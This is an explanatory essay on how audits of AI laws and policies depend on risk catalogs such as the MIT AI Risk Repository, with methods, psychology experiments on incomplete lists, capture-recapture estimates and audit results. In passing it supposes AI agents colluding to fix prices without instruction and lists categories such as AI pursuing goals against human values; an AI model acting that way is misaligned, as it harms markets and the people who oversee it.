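# How Audits of AI Risk Coverage Depend on Existing Risk Catalogs, and What They Miss

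## Risk catalogs and the audits built on them

Researchers now check laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) against lists of harms that AI might cause, to find which harms they omit. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked 684 US federal government documents, some enacted and some only proposed. Nine of them mention multi-agent risks, and one of those nine covers the risks in detail. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps using tools, with little human direction. Multi-agent risks arise when such agents interact. The agents may collude, come into conflict, or pass an error along until a whole system fails.

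A study of this kind is a coverage audit, or gap analysis. The auditor compares a body of laws, standards or company policies with a risk catalog and reports which of the catalog's risks get little attention. A risk catalog is a published, organised list of AI risks, which its makers may call a repository or a taxonomy. The auditor starts from this list, so the findings depend on which risks it includes. Hung and colleagues could report little coverage of multi-agent risks because their catalog has a row by that name.

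### The MIT AI Risk Repository

That catalog is the AI Risk Repository, a free online database that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it from risks that other people had already listed. Through a literature search and expert suggestions, they found 74 structured lists and classifications of AI risk, which they call frameworks, and copied 1,725 risk categories and subcategories from them. They define "risk" broadly, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each entry links to its source and includes quotations and page numbers, so readers can trace any risk to where it was first listed.

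Slattery and colleagues merged the lists because each was incomplete. The average framework included 8 of their final 24 kinds of risk, and the fullest included 20. The frameworks also used terms inconsistently. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

Two classification schemes sort the entries. The causal taxonomy records how a risk comes about, under three headings:

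- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or other.
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other.
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other.

If a criminal cloned a voice to cheat a family out of its savings, Slattery and colleagues would code the risk as human, intentional and post-deployment. Many real cases are harder to classify because human decisions and system behaviour often cause a harm together. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, and they put 21% of the risks they coded by entity under "other".

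The domain taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of hazard or harm, and audits use its categories. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, each of which is usually one row in an audit. The row "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers any use of AI to gain a personal advantage over others, including impersonating a relative for money, blackmailing someone, making humiliating sexual images and plagiarising an essay. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers the harms of trusting a system too much, from emotional dependence on a chatbot to following its advice in a medical emergency. "Multi-agent risks" includes collusion, conflict, cascading failure and new security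 weaknesses.

Slattery and colleagues produced these rows by trying to sort the extracted risks into an existing scheme and altering the scheme until it could hold them. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%); the rest lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the definition of a risk. The taxonomy therefore fits the risks that earlier authors had written down, but this does not establish how well it fits risks that nobody had written down. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders can reliably use it to classify novel risks.

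People also use the repository outside audits. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, governments use it for risk assessments and companies base internal controls on it. Credo AI, an AI governance company, based its framework of regulations, risk scenarios and controls partly on the repository. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, maps real-world incidents to the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest that an organisation can show due diligence by documenting how it handles each relevant subdomain.

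Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, also called the repository "a comprehensive checklist" in the launch announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. He said the group would use it to find shortcomings in how organisations respond to AI risk. In the same announcement, Slattery worried that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews may develop "collective blind spots". A shared checklist reduces that danger for the risks it includes but may increase it for those it omits, since the design reviewer, the regulator and the auditor will all be working from the same list.

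### How an audit proceeds

An auditor first chooses a risk catalog, and audits of the same kind have used different ones. Hung and colleagues used the 24 MIT subdomains, while the essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* uses a list of 29 risk subcategories in eight groups.

Next the auditor gathers documents. Hung and colleagues drew theirs from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues launched the archive from Georgetown and Purdue universities and described it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024). They hoped it would help answer, among other questions, which harms and risks governance documents neglect. The archive has its own 77 thematic codes, but it also supplies the full text of most documents, so other researchers can score the same texts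 against a catalog of their choosing.

AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, includes only documents that "directly and substantively" address AI, according to the Observatory's *Documentation*. That rule excludes most general law. For example, the archive would include a recent regulation applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI, but it excludes the Act itself, even though the Act bears on biased hiring systems. The collection also leans heavily towards recent US law and policy. A low count in AGORA therefore doesn't rule out that an older statute already covers the risk.

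The archive also defines a document in an unusual way. Screeners split a large statute, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, into separate documents for its separate AI provisions. Hung and colleagues give every document equal weight, so a section setting up a research fellowship in a flood-forecasting act counts as much as a major executive order.

Then comes the scoring. For each document and each row, Hung and colleagues use a three-point scale:

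| Score | What the document contains on that risk |
|---|---|
| 1, none | No mention |
| 2, minimal | A brief mention, a few sentences at most, with no specific measures |
| 3, good | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

Other scales draw the line elsewhere. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* reserves its top mark for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body, so a document with careful procedures and no means of enforcing them could get full marks from Hung and colleagues and fall one short there. Both are examples of closed coding, in which the scorer sorts documents only into categories fixed beforehand and has no way to add a new one. (In open coding the scorer reads for themes and adds a category whenever the existing ones do not fit.)

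A large language model, an AI system that processes text, assigned the 16,416 scores, one for each pairing of the 684 documents with the 24 rows. The scores came from an earlier joint project of the MIT group and CSET, the Georgetown centre to which the Observatory belongs. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project compared five such models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small trial for a job of this size. It chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 AGORA documents. An update in April 2026 took the total past 1,000, and Hung and colleagues selected the federal ones.

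Counting is simple after that. Hung and colleagues compute two figures for each row. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk at all, and depth is the share of those mentions that reach the top score. For multi-agent risks:

breadth = 9 / 684 ≈ 1.3%

depth = 1 / 9 ≈ 11%

The depth figure rests on nine documents, so a single new law with detailed provisions would lift it from 11% to 20%.

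Finally, the auditor calls the low rows gaps. This takes judgment, because a count doesn't show how much coverage a risk deserves. For a standard, Hung and colleagues use a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector 4, which becomes 0.75, and half of the documents on the risk mention the sector, the difference is 0.25, which points to too little attention. Hung and colleagues caution that the method makes most differences positive, and that the results rank sectors without measuring the size of any gap. A more important limit here is that the experts rated the same 24 subdomains, so a danger with no row gets neither a score from the documents nor a rating from the experts.

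### How a risk escapes an audit

Sometimes the catalog includes a risk, but the scorer misreads the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its model tends to score a document as covering a risk when the text contains governance language, which can make a neglected risk look well covered. This was a problem for the category "Governance failure", since a law that creates an oversight board is about governance but may not address how oversight breaks down. In its *AI Governance Map*, the initiative declined to rely on its own result for that category because the model had not interpreted it well enough. The scale that Hung and colleagues print includes a note against this mistake.

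Category labels can also be inconsistent or wrong. The published paper on the repository numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, the website reverses the numbers, and an appendix in Hung and colleagues swaps the two categories' descriptions. The swap is a small error in a table, but it would matter if the instructions to a scoring model repeated it.

Better reading can fix misreadings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is using spot-checks to correct its tool and is conducting a fuller validation study. But rereading can't fix the two failures discussed here, which occur when the catalog omits a risk or merges it into a broader one.

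An audit can miss a risk because the catalog has no row for it. When the MIT repository opened in August 2024, it had 23 subdomains, none of them for multi-agent risks. An auditor working from that list could have read the same nine federal documents accurately and still had no row for what they contain about interactions between agents. The finished table would not have shown that anything was missing.

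A risk can also be hidden in a broad row. The subdomain "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers eight kinds of capability, including deception, weapons development, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances). AI-driven AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces further AI systems, would most naturally fall under "AI development". But a law that contains only a page of detailed procedures on AI-designed weapons earns the top score for the whole row. A hundred such laws would make the row look thoroughly covered, and the total would be the same whether or not any of them also addressed AI-driven AI research.

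An uncatalogued risk is one that has no entry of its own in the catalog an audit uses, whether or not anyone has described it elsewhere. Even a very old danger can be uncatalogued. An emerging risk is one that is new, or newly serious, because of a recent change in what AI systems can do or how people use them. IRGC, an organisation that studies risk governance, defines the term in much the same way, and counts a familiar risk in an unfamiliar setting as emerging. For example, price-fixing between companies is a familiar risk, but it would count as emerging if AI agents did it without any manager telling them to collude.

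Emerging risks are especially likely to be missing from catalogs, because someone has to notice and describe a risk before a catalog's makers can add it. The catalog delay is the time between a risk's first public description and its entry in a catalog. Until that entry appears, an auditor who relies on the catalog cannot report the risk as a gap, no matter how many documents omit it.

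## Why an audit cannot report a risk missing from its list

### What the percentage measures

Suppose an auditor checks a country's AI laws against a catalog of 24 risks and finds that the laws address 18 of them. The auditor reports 75% coverage and names six gaps. Now suppose the catalog omits six other risks that the laws also do not address. The laws then address 18 of 30 risks, so true coverage is 60% and there are twelve gaps. Even after reading every law correctly, the auditor still reports 75% coverage and six gaps.

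More generally, let the catalog list *n* risks, of which the documents cover *c*. Let there be *u* unlisted risks, of which the documents happen to cover *k*. Then:

reported coverage = c / n

true coverage = (c + k) / (n + u)

The auditor never observes *u* or *k*. The reported figure would be 75% whether six risks were missing from the catalog or six hundred.

An audit doesn't always overstate how much the laws cover. If they covered all six unlisted risks, true coverage would be 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the audit figure would be too low. If they covered four or five of the six, the percentage would be about right, but the list of gaps would still be too short. So the claim that audits overstate coverage holds only if documents cover unlisted risks less often than listed ones. This is plausible for emerging risks, because lawmakers and catalog makers depend on the same early warnings,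 so a danger that one group missed was probably missed by the other. It is less plausible for familiar offenses in new settings. A general law against price-fixing may already cover collusion between AI agents, even if its drafters never thought about AI.

Reported coverage also changes when the catalog grows. The MIT repository went from 23 subdomains to 24. If a country's laws covered 18 of the original 23 but not the new one, its score would fall from 78% to 75% although no law had changed. Comparing audits from different years therefore requires checking that they used the same list of subdomains.

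Even a more careful auditor could not measure the 60%. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can fully list the harmful events that advanced AI might cause. Assigning probabilities to events requires being able to describe them and tell them apart, and for many AI harms nobody can yet do either. Risks are also hard to count, because one person may list "fraud" as a single risk while another divides it into five. The numbers in the example are therefore only an illustration. The argument requires only that the catalog is missing at least one risk, since the auditor cannot name that risk as a gap.

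### Four cases

A risk may be in or out of the catalog, and in or out of the documents. That gives four combinations:

| | The documents address the risk | The documents omit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The catalog lists the risk** | The auditor reports coverage | The auditor reports a gap |
| **The catalog omits the risk** | The auditor reports nothing, but open coding could find the risk | The auditor reports nothing, and open coding of the same documents cannot help |

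Audits are useful because they can show which risks on a list are not covered. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give an example from the testing of AI systems in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. Their entry for leaks of personal data lists three kinds: a system may reveal data that someone typed in, repeat data memorised in training, or pass one customer's data to another. They have built tests for the first two, so the leak between customers appears in their scheme as a visible empty slot. But that slot exists only because somebody had already thought of that kind of leak and written it down. If there were a fourth kind that nobody had named, the scheme would have no slot for it, and an audit could not report that its test was missing.

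Open coding helps when the documents mention a risk that the catalog lacks. MIT's 2024 list, for example, had no row for multi-agent risks. An open coder who started from that list could have noticed that several federal texts raised concerns about interacting agents, created a category for them, and then gone back to count how many of the other documents did not mention them. An open coder can therefore report a gap in the coverage of an unlisted risk if at least one document in the collection mentions that risk.

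If the risk is absent from both the catalog and the documents, the open coder has no passage to work from. A researcher may have described the risk in a paper or forum post that neither the catalog makers nor the lawmakers used, or nobody may have thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues' model similarly sorts catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not yet happened, and those that have happened. Auditors can find risks that someone has described by reading more widely, but finding unimagined ones takes new thinking or new experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people were using the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had even considered the side effects that later damaged its reputation. Even a careful audit of pesticide rules at that time would have had no catalog entry for those side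 effects and no text describing them.

Open coding can be extended by giving the coder more to read than laws. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a study of AI agents at work, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 short risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, then added 233 accounts of past incidents. They tried to sort all of these into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, and created a new category or subcategory when a scenario did not fit. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories. The second largest, with 21.3% of the scenarios, is the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, a gradual harm that La Malfa and colleagues think incident databases are poorly suited to catch.

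Workers in the relevant jobs gave a sample of the scenarios an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5. These ratings are a reasonable check on whether the scenarios make sense, but they can't show that the set is complete. The model learned from existing text, and its prompt specified which kinds of interaction to consider, so it may miss many of the same risks as the people who wrote that text.

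### When the catalog comes from the documents it judges

Catalog makers often take their risks from documents, which makes an audit circular when it covers those same documents. If someone compiles a catalog by listing every risk mentioned in 50 company policies, then uses it to audit those policies, every risk in the catalog will appear in at least one of them. The audit can still show that one company omits a risk another includes, which may be worth knowing, but it can't identify a risk that all 50 omit.

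Real catalogs are circular to different degrees. AIR 2024, a catalog of 314 risk types, is close to the imagined case because, according to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, its makers extracted the types from regulations and corporate policies. Auditing regulations and corporate policies against AIR 2024 would reveal differences among the documents much better than omissions they share. The MIT repository is less circular. Of its 74 source documents, 59 are journal articles, preprints or conference papers and 15 are reports, so an auditor who uses it on federal law is mostly comparing law with research. This is an advantage, although researchers and officials read one another and can easily miss the same things.

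The MIT repository's rules about what counts as a source are another filter. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of AI risk, so they excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, along with commentaries, theses and anything not in English. These rules are sensible for a review of taxonomies, but the first paper about a new danger is often about that danger alone. Such a paper would not qualify, so the repository would omit the danger until somebody included it in a broader framework.

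### Would an "other" row solve the problem?

A natural reply is to add a row called "other". Then every risk would have a place, including those the catalog makers forgot.

An "other" row can add a little open coding to a closed scheme if the auditor uses it for passages that fit nowhere else. This takes almost no effort and is worth doing, provided that somebody later reads those passages and splits them into named risks. Otherwise the row mixes different kinds of risk. For example, the "other" heading that Slattery and colleagues use for the cause of a risk holds both risks that arise from humans and AI systems acting together and risks whose source was unclear.

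But an "other" row can't reveal what the documents leave out. Suppose every law in a collection scores "no mention" on "other". The catalog may be complete, with nothing else to mention, or the laws may omit ten serious dangers that nobody listed. The auditor can't tell which, because "other" doesn't name a risk to look for. A score of "no mention" is informative only when the row names a specific risk.

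A law that requires developers to search for risks of any kind and act on what they find might protect people from a danger that no catalog names. An auditor could give the law credit in a row about the duty to search, but that row would only measure whether the law contains the duty. The auditor couldn't tell from the law's text whether developers would actually find the unlisted danger.

### Do broad categories already contain every new risk?

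The other common reply is that catalogs like MIT's have categories so broad that any new risk already belongs to one of them. This reply works whenever the safeguards for a category's existing risks also handle the new one. For example, a new type of scam is still a scam, and a law with strong general rules on fraud may be enough to deal with it.

This reply fails when the new risk needs different safeguards from the others in its row, because an audit gives one score to the whole row. In the row on dangerous capabilities, for example, rules on weapons can hide a lack of rules on AI-driven AI research. A catalog with a single row called "harm from AI" would contain every risk anyone could discover, but it would be useless for finding gaps, since almost any AI law would count as covering that row.

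Some evidence from company filings suggests that measuring coverage by type of risk inflates it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its researchers count an incident as covered when the company's filing disclosed that type of risk. They acknowledge that the filing may not have described the incident adequately, and that matching incidents to the text of the filings would produce fewer covered ones. An audit that scores laws by subdomain could inflate coverage in the same way.

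Readers may also interpret a broad label more narrowly than its definition. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested the hypothesis that people interpret the description of a category through its typical examples. If that is right, someone who reads "dangerous capabilities" will think of weapons and hacking, and may overlook less typical capabilities even when the definition names them. Their experiments were about judgments of probability, so they are only suggestive evidence about how people score laws, and weaker evidence about how a language model does.

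Narrower rows would help with risks buried in broad ones, but would also make it more likely that a new risk has no row at all. A practical compromise is to keep the broad rows and list the important risks in each one separately beneath it.

### Experiments on incomplete lists

The rows missing from an incomplete list would do less harm if readers noticed that it was incomplete and corrected for it. Whether they do is a separate question from the logical argument so far.

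Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic experiment in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram with one branch for each possible cause of a failure, in this case a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch of their tree.

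If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the removed branches into "all other problems". The figures that Slovic and colleagues give, including those for a later group of professional mechanics, show how far short they fell:

| Who saw which tree | People | Average share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
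| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students reassigned most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26.4% of failures, while those who saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches blamed the battery for 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failure from all causes combined to be less likely. This suggests that a shorter risk catalog can make the total danger look smaller.

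The instructions had warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A careful auditor would put a very similar disclaimer under a table of results, but the warning didn't help much here.

Expertise seems to reduce people's insensitivity to missing branches without removing it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive as lay people, even though the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", against 16% for the students who saw the same shortened tree. The exact difference doesn't mean much, because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. But in a later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, and still failed to adjust completely.

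Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** causes that are not on the page are harder to bring to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where one branch ends and another begins, so they may count a missing cause under a branch that they can see.
- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

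To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is a broader account. Under this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a description generally seems more probable when it spells out its parts than when it lumps them together. People therefore give too little probability to "all other problems", which names none of its parts. The theory has exceptions, and Hadjichristidis and colleagues found results that contradicted its prediction.

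The explanations suggest different remedies for an auditor. If the cause is availability, readers need help thinking of unlisted risks. If it is ambiguity, the rows need clearer definitions. Credibility is harder to remedy because trusting a competent list maker is often reasonable, and readers will place that trust in a catalog from a well-known university.

These experiments are limited evidence about audits because the students and mechanics estimated how often familiar things go wrong, while an auditor scores documents against definitions. The findings apply less to the scoring than to what happens afterwards, when a policymaker looks at a table with 24 rows and forms an impression of how much is missing.

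### What people leave out when they write the list

The makers of a catalog have a different task, which is to produce the list. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how well people list their own objectives. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision, and then to tick every relevant objective on a master list. Any objective that a student ticked but had not written down was one the student cared about but had failed to think of.

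In the first study, 62 students considered how to choose a business school. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which they had thought of 6.0 themselves and missed 7.6. The missed objectives included about four of each student's ten most important. A second study, with 70 executive students, gave similar results even when the students ranked the objectives a week later, when it would have been harder to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In this study, 35% of the students had not written down the objective they ranked first.

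The third study tested whether people missed objectives because they had not tried hard enough. It gave 28 students who were choosing a real summer internship a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had thought of 7.4. Bond and colleagues also included a bogus objective, about mentoring other employees, to catch careless answers. The students rated it only 2.9, so they were not just approving of everything they saw.

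Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an idea, and some of the ticked objectives may have mattered less in the decision than their ratings suggest. Still, the gap is large, which is an argument for catalogs. A lawmaker who starts from scratch will probably forget many things that a list would have brought to mind.

The same study also shows the weakness of lists. Bond and colleagues built their first master list of 28 objectives through brainstorming, discussion and conversations with former students, but it left out the school's ranking. They discovered this only because the form let students write in objectives that matched nothing on the list, and several did. For the second study they added ranking, diversity and alumni support.

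In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for ways to help people produce fuller lists. The two most effective methods were giving people the names of categories and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Showing sample objectives helped less. The warning in the fault-tree experiment had little effect, perhaps because nobody asked the participants to act on it. This suggests that a catalog is more useful for finding new risks when reviewers use its headings as prompts and are explicitly told to name what is missing than when they work through it as a finished checklist.

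To test directly whether a risk catalog makes people overlook more of the risks it omits, researchers could have practitioners assess the same AI system, some with a catalog and some without, and compare what each group missed. In the nearest recent experiment, La Malfa and colleagues had 26 workers classify the risks of AI agents using three taxonomies, and the workers found the one designed for workplace agents the easiest to use. That shows that a more specific list is easier to apply, but leaves open whether using a list makes people miss more of the risks outside it.

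### Estimating how many risks are missing

An auditor can't name unlisted risks but may be able to estimate how many there are. Capture-recapture is a method ecologists developed for counting animals. A researcher catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later takes a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

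Two lists of risks can stand in for the two catches. Suppose one catalog has 40 risks, another has 30, and they share 20. Two-thirds of the second catalog's risks also appear in the first. If the second is a fair sample of all risks, then the first must contain about two-thirds of them:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the two catalogs name 50 different risks (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves an estimated 10 that neither has.

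Epidemiologists use the method to check disease records. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compares telephone surveillance for sudden paralysis in children in Italy's Marche region with hospital discharge records. The surveillance had found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children, while the overlap between the two sources implied 3.84. The surveillance therefore caught about 14% of the estimated cases, a share that nobody could have calculated from its records alone.

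The method depends on conditions that are easier to meet when counting patients than when counting risks. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of French medical databases, lists several: both sources must define a case identically, the population must not change during the study, the researchers must recognise every duplicate, and the sources must be independent. All of these are hard to meet with risk catalogs. Two catalogs may use "privacy" for different risks, so even counting the 20 shared risks takes judgment. New risks also keep appearing while people compile the catalogs.

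The worst problem is the assumption of independence, because catalog makers read one another's work. In the example of catalogs with 40 and 30 risks, if the makers of the second copy another 10 risks from the first, the second catalog has 40 risks and shares 30. The estimated total falls to 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53, and the estimated number of unseen risks falls from 10 to about 3. If they copy everything in the first catalog, the second has 50 risks and shares 40, so the estimated total is exactly 50 and the estimated number unseen is zero. The real number of unseen risks has not changed. Copying increases the overlap without any new search for risks, and the formula gives a lower estimate of unseen risks when the overlap is larger.

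Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, show how large this error can be. They study lists of people with drug problems, where one agency may refer a person directly to another. They compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. In one simulation, they set the true total at 200,000 and simulated referrals from two of the lists to a third. An analysis that assumed the lists were independent estimated a total of 154,400, so it accounted for fewer than half of the 86,595 people missing from all three lists.

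Statisticians can add terms to a model to allow for lists that depend on each other, but they need to know how the lists depend. When Jones and colleagues analysed real English data, four models fitted the observed numbers perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000, and the data alone could not determine which was right. To know how risk catalogs depend on each other, somebody would have to trace who copied what from whom.

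Comparing the MIT repository with one of the 74 frameworks it merged would be close to the worst possible case, because the overlap would be nearly total and the estimated number of missing risks would be almost zero. Comparing two of the original frameworks would be better if their authors worked separately, but some risks would still be much more likely to be listed than others. Slattery and colleagues found AI system safety in more than 75% of frameworks, multi-agent risks in 7%, and AI welfare in 3%. Two catalogs will tend to share the well-known risks and both miss the obscure ones, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate can occasionally be too high instead, if the makers of a new catalog deliberately concentrate on what an older one left out and the two therefore share little.

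An estimate from catalogs that share sources is therefore best read as a rough minimum. An auditor can infer from it that at least several risks are probably missing, but not which ones to add to the next audit. The estimate also counts only risks that had some chance of getting onto one of the lists, so comparing more catalogs would not add a danger that nobody has yet imagined.

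## What document-mapping audits have found

Researchers who have run coverage audits agree fairly well about the familiar risks. They find that security and reliability are among the best covered, while most economic harms are among the least. They agree much less about some newer dangers, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, partly because they started from different lists of risks.

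### US federal documents

Hung and colleagues published the most recent of these audits in September 2026. Their 684 federal documents are those whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are their results for eleven of the 24 subdomains:

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
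| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
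| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | none |

The number of documents that mention a risk is often a poor guide to how thoroughly they cover it. Nearly half of the documents mention system security, but fewer than a quarter of those set out detailed measures. Few documents mention toxic content, but those that do are more likely to go into detail than documents mentioning any other subdomain. For every subdomain, less than half of the documents that mention it cover it in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that some of the brief mentions may be "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without writing anything enforceable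 about it, though they add that length and detail alone can't establish this.

A count as low as nine is sensitive to mistakes by the language model that did the scoring. If the model wrongly found a mention in 1% of the 684 documents, it would add about seven to the count. The MIT group found that the model tends to overstate coverage, so the finding of neglect is probably correct. This bias also makes the zero for AI welfare more believable and the high counts at the top of the table less believable.

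The empty row for AI welfare also raises the score that Hung and colleagues give each sector of the economy. The score measures how far federal attention falls short of the sector's vulnerability, as rated by experts. They square the sector's 24 differences, one per row, then average them and take the square root, which makes large differences count for more. No document mentions AI welfare, so the difference in that row is the full expert rating. If a sector had a difference of 0.40 on each of the other 23 rows and 0.75 on AI welfare, its score would be 0.42 instead of 0.40. The effect is small but could change the order of the sectors, so Hung and colleagues also ran the calculation without the row.

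Hung and colleagues think some risks get little attention because officials write most readily about risks that fit an established regulatory category, as privacy and security do. Multi-agent risks have no such category, and it is still unclear who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm. This explanation is reasonable, but the counts can't show whether it is correct.

AI-driven AI research has no row of its own. The closest row is dangerous capabilities, which has good coverage in 40 documents. Someone would have to reread those documents to find out whether any of them discuss AI-driven AI research.

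### The wider archive

In the full AGORA archive of about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most documents cover system security, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency. The fewest cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

Federal documents make up about two-thirds of the wider archive, so its similar results are mostly the same evidence, not independent confirmation. The differences are more informative. Competitive dynamics, the danger that rival companies or countries rush out unsafe systems, ranks fourth among the federal documents but drops out of the top five in the wider archive, while transparency enters the top five. The state, foreign and other texts presumably contain less about international rivalry and more about people's rights to know what a system is doing.

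The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the archive behind its map leans towards the United States and consists mainly of government documents in English, many of them only proposals. It warns against treating these documents as representative of the world and describes the scores as "indicative of broad patterns rather than precise measurements".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative raised another possibility when discussing an earlier version of the map. Few documents may cover a risk because the subject gets little attention anywhere, in which case the low count isn't evidence that lawmakers neglect it more than others do.

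### The same neglect in the research lists

The MIT catalog's sources provide some evidence for that possibility. Of the 74 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues merged, only about five included multi-agent risks and only two included AI welfare. Federal documents also mention these two categories least, and researchers were only slightly ahead of lawmakers in covering them.

Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks concentrate on language models and give less attention to AI agents and their interactions. Of the risks they classified by timing, 62% arise after deployment and only 13% before it. They warn that too much focus on deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development. Such threats, which would include some dangers of AI-driven AI research, may therefore be harder to find in the frameworks.

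The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. Because the subdomains had to fit all 74 frameworks together, almost any single framework would look incomplete by comparison, so the average measures how much the frameworks differ from one another.

Only two of the documents found in the literature search for the MIT catalog included AI welfare. If the search had missed them, the catalog might have had no row for the subject. Without that row, Hung and colleagues could not have reported their most extreme result, zero mentions of AI welfare in 684 documents.

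### Franklin's grid

Covi Franklin published an audit with quite different rows in April 2026, in the essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*. Franklin picked 21 prominent governance instruments, including the European Union's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Franklin also drew up the 29 subcategories and scored every instrument on each from 0 to 3.

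The average of the 609 scores was 0.64, which is closer to a bare mention than to a provision. After Franklin combined the subcategories into their eight groups, 58% of the results were 0 and 2% were 3. The enforceable provisions came almost entirely from two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

Franklin's results match the MIT ones on economic harms. The "Economic & Systemic" group had the lowest average, 0.30, followed by "Human & Societal" at 0.35. Franklin used different documents, rows and scoring rules from Hung and colleagues, so this agreement is much better evidence of neglect than the agreement between the federal study and the wider AGORA map.

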